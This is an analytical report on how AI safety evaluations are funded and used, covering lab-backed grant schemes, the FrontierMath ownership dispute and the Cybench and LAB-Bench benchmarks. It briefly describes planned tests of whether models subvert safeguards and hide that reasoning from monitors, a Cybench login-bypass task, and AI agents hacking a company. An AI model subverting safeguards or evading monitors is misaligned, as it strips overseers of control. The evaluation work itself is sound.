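These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers found outsiders' papers by searching for each topic, and a paper on bias apparently lost no marks for ignoring carbon emissions, since the outsiders' average could hardly have reached 2.64 otherwise. A lab that covered two of the seven topics as thoroughly as outsiders do and ignored the other five would average 2 × 2.64 ÷ 7, or 0.75, almost exactly what developers scored. Developers' reports did lack detail as well as breadth, since few reached the top score on any topic. But the scores measure only how fully a report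 describes a test, so a detailed report on a useless test could still get a 3.

Developers also differed, with Google averaging 1.30, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and the French lab Mistral 0.32. The average for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the earlier figure covers only four models. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies leave it out to avoid looking bad.

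Grants cannot fill all of these gaps. Only about 15 of the developers' 186 reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders wrote little about them either. Developers know how many of these workers they used, where the workers live, what they paid them and how much computing a training run took. Without this information, researchers funded to study labour or emissions produce mostly estimates.

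Counts of research papers show a smaller difference between companies and universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) started with 9,439 papers on generative AI, written by authors at five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The study used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories by title and abstract. In a separate keyword search of all the papers, high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

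Strauss and colleagues concluded that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in real use. Their figures support that, but universities seem to neglect these risks almost as much. The difference between the two depends heavily on the subject. The table gives the number of papers, with each institution credited for its share of the authors, and the percentage of the group's generative AI papers that number represents.

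| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

Accuracy made up twice as large a share of companies' papers as of universities' papers, which makes commercial sense because customers notice when a model invents facts. Medicine and misinformation made up less than half as large a share of companies' papers as of universities' papers. However, the keyword search is crude. It looked for behavioural risks with words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasive", so it would miss a paper on emotional dependence that used none of them.

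The comparison is also only an indirect test of what funders support, because much university research is unconnected to the programmes that fund evaluation. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that prioritises unlikely catastrophes over present harms. If they are right about the philosophy, grants from foundations that share it will do little to close the gaps.

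*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) shows which safety topics labs used to publish little or nothing about. The researchers, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to one of 11 categories based on its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices. They put 31 papers under better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, and 19 under interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Nine papers, or 11%, were about safety evaluations. None of the 80 was specifically about risks from interactions between AI systems, and the researchers expected work on that subject to progress slowly without outside money.

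### What the counts miss

Counting papers is a poor way to measure how much labs test their models. Labs usually report their tests of a new model in a system card, a document released with the model. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, and Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. Reuel and colleagues included system cards but left out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because those covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. So none of the three studies compares how much labs and outsiders test for dangerous abilities.

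Labs also leave a lot of their research unpublished. Delaney and colleagues suggest several reasons, including competition, national security, the risk of helping attackers, and the effort of writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024, which may have been partly deliberate.

Selective publication can hide most of a lab's evaluation work. Suppose a lab completes 40 studies on evaluation and 40 on other safety topics, but publishes only four of the evaluation studies and 20 of the others. Readers might conclude that evaluation was a sixth of the lab's safety research when it was half.

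Delaney and colleagues tried to get around this by asking what labs had reason to study, published or not, given concerns about reputation, regulation and usefulness. A lab that tests its models can reassure customers, satisfy regulators and learn how to make the models more capable, so labs probably do much more evaluation than the 11% figure for papers suggests. But the same incentives encourage tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. Counting tests would not reveal this problem, so a funder could learn more by asking a lab's safety staff what they are working on and which results they would like someone else to check.

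### Should outsiders test for the same dangers?

Outside funders and labs worry about many of the same abilities. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous no matter who tests it. Open Philanthropy's 2025 priorities included hacking and the ability to undermine human oversight, and labs also test for both. In its *AISF Biosecurity RFP* (2024), the AI Safety Fund, which labs helped pay for, requested benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. The RFP's reading list for one topic included a paper by Anthropic.

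Delaney and colleagues argued that governments and philanthropists should support safety evaluations regardless of how much labs do, as a check on tests that are too easy. The assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 show how independent work can usefully overlap with a lab's own. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not tried it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has good reason to study these claims itself, but outsiders also need independent evidence.

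The same authors also warned that funders who ignore labs' research plans could waste money duplicating the labs' work. They wanted funders to consider backing different approaches, so that society would not depend on a single one. Duplication also takes experts away from other work. A security specialist who spends six months writing another hacking benchmark can't spend that time testing whether a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants.

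A second test is worth funding if it can catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose a lab's test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If an outside test also misses it 20% of the time but its errors are independent, both tests will miss the model only 4% of the time. If the outside test uses similar tasks and fails for the same reasons, both will miss it close to 20% of the time. An outsider with different tasks, better agent software or deeper access is therefore much more useful than one who builds a close copy of the lab's test.

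The case for funding questions that labs also study is strongest when a decision to release a model or pause its training depends on the result. It is weak for another general benchmark of an ability that several labs and nonprofits already measure, especially if nobody has checked whether the existing scores predict anything.

### Who controls grants backed by labs and vendors?

Several funds pay outside researchers with money from AI labs or their suppliers. These companies can influence the research by choosing the topics or helping to choose which projects are funded.

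| Scheme | Money | Who sets the topics | Who picks the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million from four companies and several philanthropies | The fund, originally around a focus the companies announced | The fund's managers, originally with an advisory committee |
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | An expert panel and the coalition's funders |
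| Multi-agent safety call | Up to $10 million | The funders, including Google DeepMind | The funders jointly |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million across four areas | The foundation | The foundation |
| Open Benchmarks Grants | $3 million commitment, at least partly in services | Snorkel AI, though applicants can propose others | Snorkel AI, with advice from a committee |

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest case of companies paying outsiders to study the companies' own concerns. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*, the fund would focus mainly on new evaluations and red-teaming methods for potentially dangerous abilities. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund with advice from a committee of independent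 experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies.

According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund invited researchers to its first round. It then held an open competition for the second and chose 11 of more than 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, about seven of the 11 projects mainly test models or the people who use them. Two of these measure how much AI tools help people, which is harder to arrange than giving a model a set of questions. No title mentions bias, privacy or working conditions.

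According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, applications for second-round money to evaluate AI agents closed in January 2025, but the winners were not public until 11 December. The Meridian Institute's announcement in June that it was closing probably added to the delay. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, then took over the fund. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The Forum described the second-round review as rigorous but did not name the reviewers. Now that the independent administrator is gone, publishing the reviewers' names and any ties they have to the companies would help.

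OpenAI had less control over the Alignment Project. Funders could use their own criteria, but OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that could receive grants.

In explaining the grant, OpenAI said that labs are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage." It wanted outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that might not fit any lab's plans.

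Comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up. Suppose a lab team could complete either four model tests or two theory papers in a year, and a university group could complete either one test or one paper. The lab gives up half a paper for each test it runs, while the university gives up a whole one. The lab should therefore run the tests and the university should write the papers, even though the lab is better at both.

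This is a good reason for a lab to pay outsiders for theory, but a poor guide to evaluation, where a test's value can depend on who runs it. An independent test of whether a lab's model is dangerous can be worth more than a cheaper one run by the lab itself.

The 2026 call on multi-agent safety, meaning the risks that arise when AI agents interact, covers a subject on which Delaney and colleagues had found no specific lab papers. Its funders are Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that no lab can solve the problem alone, since agents from many organisations will soon deal with one another.

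According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, three papers inspired the funding call's topics, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation itself. The topics include realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces, and methods for detecting dangerous behaviour that appears only in groups of agents. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, but all the funders consider the applications, and each can attach further conditions to the projects it pays for.

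The call also requires applicants to identify a failure of markets, coordination or incentives that makes companies unlikely to solve the problem, a criterion that Schmidt Sciences left out of its own 2026 call. For example, a project to stop an online shop's purchasing agent from overpaying would do badly, because the shop already has good reason to solve that problem. A study of whether agents from rival shops learn to fix prices would do better, because the shops might profit from the higher prices. This is a sensible test for any fund with a company among its backers, but it would be more convincing if people without ties to the company applied it.

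The OpenAI Foundation could soon have more influence than all these schemes. It expects to invest $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research in the years ahead, far more than any evaluation programme has spent. In an essay, Zaremba calls for independent evaluators and public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy models safely, but mentions no open call or outside selection panel. An evaluator that takes this money and tests OpenAI's models would be safer with several years of guaranteed funding and other donors.

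### Benchmarks as a supplier's market research

Snorkel AI sells training data, so its interest differs from that of the labs. Benchmarks that expose what agents cannot do also suggest which data its customers might buy next. Its *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026) calls for tests with more complex environments and outputs, and longer periods of independent work. It says that the best open benchmarks create new directions for AI development, and that evaluation also supplies rewards for training.

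Snorkel's job advertisement for the person who runs the programme (*Technical Program Manager*, on Built In) explicitly connects the grants to the company's business. The duties include turning lessons from the grants into plans for Snorkel's data and research. The same person develops and applies the acceptance criteria.

Snorkel AI's *Funding the next wave of frontier benchmarks* names a six-member steering committee, mostly academics, and says the company does not direct the committee's decisions. One member, Chris Ré, co-founded Snorkel. Another, Fred Sala, works at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which is involved in two of the first six projects the company highlighted. This does not show favouritism, since these are active research groups and members may have recused themselves, but a published rule on conflicts of interest would help.

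Applicants should also check what they would receive. The launch announcement offered selected teams "funding", among other support, but Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions* say that the programme provides no cash and that any stated grant amount is the estimated value of services. So the $3 million is hard to compare with the same sum from a foundation. Expert help with data can still be very valuable to a team that needs people to write and check tasks.

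Grantees own what they make but have to release it under a licence that lets anyone use it. This makes a benchmark easy to inspect and rerun, but it also lets labs train on the questions.

### What FrontierMath shows about ownership

The FrontierMath math benchmark is the best case for studying how lab funding affects outside evaluation, because so many of the funding terms are public. Epoch AI, which built it, approached several potential funders before it agreed to work with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI planned to hold back. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with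 anyone else.

Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's role when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Their agreement required OpenAI's permission to do so, which Epoch AI received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and used the model's FrontierMath score in its marketing. Most of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI later admitted that the agreement had allowed it to tell the mathematicians an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically.

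Epoch AI told critics it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material for training (*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong). Epoch AI also cited the held-back problems as an independent safeguard, but bruce noted in *bruce's Shortform* that the project's lead had said this set did not exist yet.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not check whether it had complied. Access can also help a lab that never trains on the problems. If engineers try 20 versions of a model and keep the one that does best on FrontierMath, its score will partly reflect luck on those problems. Other labs could not do the same, so comparing their models with OpenAI's would not be entirely fair.

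The 50 held-back problems are a useful check only for large distortions. If a model solves a quarter of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and is equally good at new problems, its score on the other 50 could still differ by up to about 13 percentage points by chance. Epoch AI could detect a score inflated from 10% to 25%, but would often miss one inflated from 20% to 25%. OpenAI would also have the statements of the 50 problems, so it could ask its own experts to solve them.

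The best defence of the arrangement is that the benchmark might never have existed at this scale without OpenAI's money. Epoch AI also kept the right to publish unfavourable results about any model, including OpenAI's. Most of the trouble came from secrecy and from letting OpenAI own questions used to test its own models, rather than from its choice of subject or grantee.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It could do this while still taking money from labs, and OpenAI later commissioned harder problems. A foundation could have gone further by paying for enough private problems to make scores on the held-back set precise, and by letting Epoch AI keep ownership of the problems.

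Labs have since paid for mathematical checking more openly. In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which funds basic science, announced $15 million in money and resources for mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, including $5 million pledged by OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). This time the mathematicians can know who is paying before they start, and they will check finished work instead of writing questions that one lab can study in advance.

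## Has grant-funded evaluation work been used, and how quickly does it age?

Government testers have used grant-funded benchmarks to examine new models before release, sometimes within months of the benchmarks' publication. It is much less clear whether the results changed any decision. The benchmarks have also aged quickly, and one of the best-documented was replaced by its own makers in less than two years.

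That benchmark, LAB-Bench, tests biology research skills. Like Cybench, which tests hacking, it came out of Open Philanthropy's 2023 call. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,946,250 to FutureHouse, a nonprofit that aims to build AI systems for scientific research, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. This grant and Stanford's grant for hacking benchmarks made up nearly a quarter of the $25 million paid out through the call.

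### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 problems from professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams race to break into a system and find a secret string called the flag. It puts each problem in a virtual environment where an agent can run commands and read the results. An agent scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 if it doesn't.

In one problem, the agent has to get into a website that requires a password and one-time codes. The agent has the site's source code, in which one file reveals the password and another checks the codes so loosely that it accepts the value "true". An agent that notices both mistakes can log in and collect the flag. Zhang and colleagues also divided problems into subtasks, such as naming the file with the password, so that an agent can earn partial credit.

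Cybench measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each problem, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The best of the eight models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 problems. Without subtasks to guide them, none of the models solved a problem that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), now CAISI, ran Cybench on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. It allowed ten attempts at each problem. Claude solved 32.5% of the problems in at least one attempt and o1 solved 45%, according to the joint reports on each model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

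The o1 report also includes results for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the version available when Cybench came out. These results show how much test conditions matter.

| Model | Conditions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Cybench paper: one attempt, up to 15 steps | 17.5% |
| Same model | US institute: average attempt, up to 100 messages | 26.2% |
| Same model | US institute: best of ten attempts | 32.5% |
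| o1 | US institute: average attempt, up to 100 messages | 34.5% |
| o1 | US institute: best of ten attempts | 45.0% |

More than half of the rise from 17.5% to 45% therefore happened without a newer model. The institute allowed more steps and attempts, used different agent software, and fixed bugs in some problems, so a benchmark can age partly because testers get better at running it.

The hardest problem that o1 solved had taken the first human team 75 minutes. All 16 problems that had taken people longer remained unsolved, so at the end of 2024 Cybench could still measure much more improvement.

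The UK institute used its own 47 hacking tasks, 32 of them private. On the easiest group, Claude succeeded at 90% and o1 at 79%, whereas o1 had beaten Claude on Cybench. Neither gap is large enough to show which model was better at hacking, because Cybench's standard error was about 8 percentage points and the UK institute said its own results for the two models were within the margin of error. Using both tests at least kept readers from making too much of either ranking.

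### LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench is a set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. A model may have to work out how many pieces an enzyme will cut a DNA sequence into, find what went wrong in an experiment, or read a figure from a research paper. The public version has 1,967 questions in eight categories, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. FutureHouse also tested biologists with PhD-level training, whose scores serve as a human baseline.

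The US institute used five of the eight categories. It gave the models DNA-analysis software for the questions on sequences and on cloning (assembling pieces of DNA). The upgraded Claude did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and significantly worse on the other three categories. o1 matched the experts only on tables. But o1 also matched them on cloning when the institute asked it each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer.

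Multiple choice inflates some of these scores. The US institute rewrote five types of sequence question so that models had to supply their own answers, and scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379 for the length of a DNA fragment. A list of options would have helped the model correct these errors.

By late 2025, models had passed human level on LAB-Bench's cloning questions and were close to the maximum score in some other categories. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) therefore built a successor, *LABBench2*, with more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require a written answer. A model may have to find the right paper before it can read a figure, or design a whole cloning procedure that software then checks by simulation. Scores were 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and subject.

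The new test may not stay hard for long. The models Laurent and colleagues tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which are now about a year old. Searching specialist databases was still among their hardest tasks, even with web access.

Cybench has probably aged too. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and, by 2025, some expert-level tasks that typically need more than ten years of experience. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company. Solving a puzzle that takes a good team 75 minutes is now poor evidence of the most that agents can do.

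### How much useful life is left after a grant?

FrontierMath shows how quickly even a very hard test can age. The best models scored under 2% when it came out in November 2024. OpenAI reported 25% for o3 the following month, under the favourable conditions described earlier. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of that year.

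FrontierMath went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about 22 months. LAB-Bench was published in July 2024, and its successor followed 21 months later. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a typical lifespan, but two- or three-year grants look slow by comparison.

Cotra announced the 2023 call on 10 November. The table assumes that a team fixes the difficulty of its tasks on the day a call opens, and that the tasks then last 22 months, as FrontierMath did.

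| Project | Call to award | Award to results | Useful life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 4 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| Cybench | 8 months | 1 month | 13 months |
| Center for Open Science, if results come at the end | 8 months | 24 months | None (10 months late) |
| UC Berkeley cyber benchmark, if results come at the end | 4 months | 36 months | None (18 months late) |

Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* describes the third project, a $1.7 million benchmark of whether models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research. The fourth came from the 2025 call. Both teams can avoid the problem by publishing early versions or making the tasks harder as they go. A sensible grant agreement would have them write the hardest tasks last and check the difficulty against the newest models just before publication.

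LAB-Bench and Cybench came out quickly partly because their makers had a head start. Cybench appeared the month after the recorded date of Stanford's award, so most of the work on the first version must have been done earlier. The funding may have been agreed informally before the recorded date, and Zhang and colleagues do thank Open Philanthropy for funding. Even so, a funder shouldn't assume that a team starting from nothing could publish in nine months, or credit the grant alone for the first version.

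### Ways to make the work last longer

Open Philanthropy's main response was to ask for harder tasks. This works at first, since every model scored lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench. A wide range of difficulty may help more. In late 2024, o1 solved Cybench's easiest problems on every attempt but was still far from solving the hardest, while models already matched experts in some LAB-Bench categories. Harder tasks also cost more to write, and FrontierMath's history suggests that even extremely difficult ones may keep a benchmark useful for only about two years.

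Private test sets protect against a different problem, contamination. Zhang and colleagues cite an example from another benchmark, built from a student hacking competition. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but got no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. This drop strongly suggests that the model had seen the 2022 problems, although the 2023 problems may also have been harder.

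Cybench uses recent problems, nearly half of them from after December 2023, to reduce the risk that models had seen the solutions in training. This protected the results for most of the models tested, but not for models trained later, because the problems and solutions are public. Keeping the tasks private would have helped, but scores would still rise as models get better at hacking.

Continuous maintenance is another response. Zhang and colleagues designed Cybench so that others could add problems, and intended it to stay relevant "for years to come". Maintenance also includes fixing existing problems, and there is good evidence that this is needed. The US institute found and fixed faulty problems in Cybench that would have distorted its results. But the institute was an outside user, and a funder can't count on users to share their fixes.

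Open Philanthropy has paid at least one benchmark designer to continue. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* lists a two-year grant of $265,000 in April 2025, following support in January 2024. The second grant came nine months after the 2023 call closed, so Kang did not have to wait for another call. A small follow-on grant costs much less than a new benchmark, and the team already knows where the old tasks fail.

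Methods can outlast any particular set of tasks. Cybench measures a problem's difficulty by how long a human team needed to solve it. This measure predicted fairly well which problems agents could solve, and evaluators can apply it to new problems. The UK's Inspect software has also stayed in use longer than some of the tests that run on it. The US institute moved Cybench and a test of machine-learning skills to Inspect, and could replace either one without building a new system. Open Philanthropy's $1.92 million grant to Stanford for more robust measurement funds this kind of work, but it will take years to learn whether the methods still work on new models.

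Old tests still have some uses. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran two benchmarks on an open-weight model to practise testing together. NIST acknowledged that the benchmarks were likely saturated, but the scores hardly mattered for this purpose. A saturated test can also show whether a cheaper or smaller model has caught up with last year's best, which is useful to know when the test measures a dangerous ability.

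### Do funded benchmarks speed up AI?

Developers can use a good benchmark to find out what their models can't yet do and to check quickly whether a change has helped. High scores can also attract investors. If faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, funding a benchmark could increase the risk of catastrophe that the funder wants to measure.

Before opening its 2023 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for outside opinions on whether the work would speed up AI development. Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI but thought two benefits outweighed this. Benchmarks could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and they would make it possible to tie precautions to particular abilities.

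Cotra was also worried about the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten funders each consider a project that is slightly harmful overall, and their estimates of its value vary. Even if nine decide against it, the most optimistic one can fund it alone. To guard against this, Cotra sent a survey to 47 senior people who worked on reducing existential risks from AI.

Of the 47 people asked, 30 replied. Eleven were positive about the call, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, only 18 of the 47 (38%) would have been against it. This is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy was not acting against the majority view in this group. It is much weaker evidence that the call was a good idea, because Cotra chose the group and respondents were told to ignore other uses of the money when answering the main question. Daniel Kokotajlo,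 who was positive, thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

The respondents also had ties to the field that would benefit. They included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Paul Christiano, Cotra's husband. Cotra disclosed the marriage and said that ARC Evals, the team in Christiano's organisation that later became METR, could not apply.

Oliver Habryka, one of two respondents who explained their reservations, leaned positive but said his view depended on how much advanced agent research the call paid for. Fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million seemed fine to him, but he thought a $5 million run to train models on many games would be bad. Critics later pointed out that at least two of the grants went to professors who also develop agents. This is hard to avoid because people who build agents are often the ones who know how to test them, but it makes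 the two kinds of work harder to separate.

Nate Soares did not know whether the call would be good or bad, but he was more concerned that the tests wouldn't help. He thought they could create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when they showed danger. He would rather have seen the effort go into firm limits on AI's abilities. This objection has held up well because it would apply even if benchmarks did not speed up AI.

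The grantees' own papers give the acceleration argument some support. Laurent and colleagues hope LABBench2 will help advance AI tools for research, and say access to scientific databases should become "a key development focus". They also wrote programs that check many of the answers automatically, which developers could use as rewards in training. These uses were foreseeable, because FutureHouse was already trying to build AI scientists when Open Philanthropy funded it.

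Zhang and colleagues accepted that releasing Cybench might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. They released it anyway because similar tools were already public, defenders could use agents to find flaws, and governments needed evidence that others could check. They also argued that the risk was limited because agents could not yet complete difficult hacking tasks. That last argument was reasonable in 2024 but no longer holds, so anyone releasing a similar benchmark now would need a better one.

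Nobody can tell from rising scores how much a benchmark contributed to them. FrontierMath scores could have risen because labs optimized for the test, or because their models got better at mathematics generally. Cybench probably had little effect, because it has only 40 problems and OpenAI and the UK institute already had their own hacking tests. A benchmark with thousands of automatically graded tasks in a field that labs had neglected would be a more serious concern. A funder could limit the risk by sharing such tasks only with testers, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the results.

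### Citation, adoption and decisions

Funders can point to three levels of use, which are easy to confuse. People may cite a benchmark in a paper or policy argument, testers may use it to test models, or a result may lead a lab or government to act differently, for example by delaying a release or adding a safeguard.

LAB-Bench and Cybench have clearly reached the second level. Labs as well as the US institute have used LAB-Bench in their own testing, and OpenAI wrote a version of its laboratory-procedure questions that required full answers. Cybench received expert review within months of publication, which is rare for an academic benchmark. The US institute had experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' attempts and comment on how realistic the problems were and what the models' strengths might mean for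 real attacks.

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy said that testers had already used several benchmarks from the 2023 call to evaluate models before release, and had used other tasks privately. It credited both the US and UK governments with using LAB-Bench and Cybench, but the published reports attribute the work on both benchmarks to the American side. The UK institute did not publish its biology results, so it may have used LAB-Bench without saying so.

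In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy also cited the findings on Claude's biology skills to argue that the US institute's work was important. The group already wanted stronger oversight.

The evidence for the third level is weak. Both joint reports say that readers should not take the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate to release. The institutes shared early findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released the two models, so the companies could have acted on those findings, but the reports record no resulting change.

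The tests may still have been useful. If a test finds no serious danger, releasing the model may be the right response, and the public has gained some independent evidence. But the US institute said it was uncertain how o1's biology scores translated into real-world risk, and it wanted uplift studies of people doing laboratory work. Until testers can say what score would be dangerous, a lab has no obvious reason to change its plans because of a score.

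To learn whether grant-funded evaluations affected decisions, a good review would ask labs and officials which results they saw, when they saw them, and what they would have done otherwise. It would also check what happened to projects that were not funded. The UK's Alignment Project, for example, could compare its 60 funded projects with the 41 it shortlisted but rejected. If many of the rejected teams used other money to do the work they had proposed, the grants added less than a list of publications suggests.

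Lists of finished work are easier to produce than evidence that the work was used. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the AI Safety Fund supported new benchmarks for virology and for bacterial threats, including SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. A funder deciding whether to pay for an update also needs to know who used the scores and what they did next.
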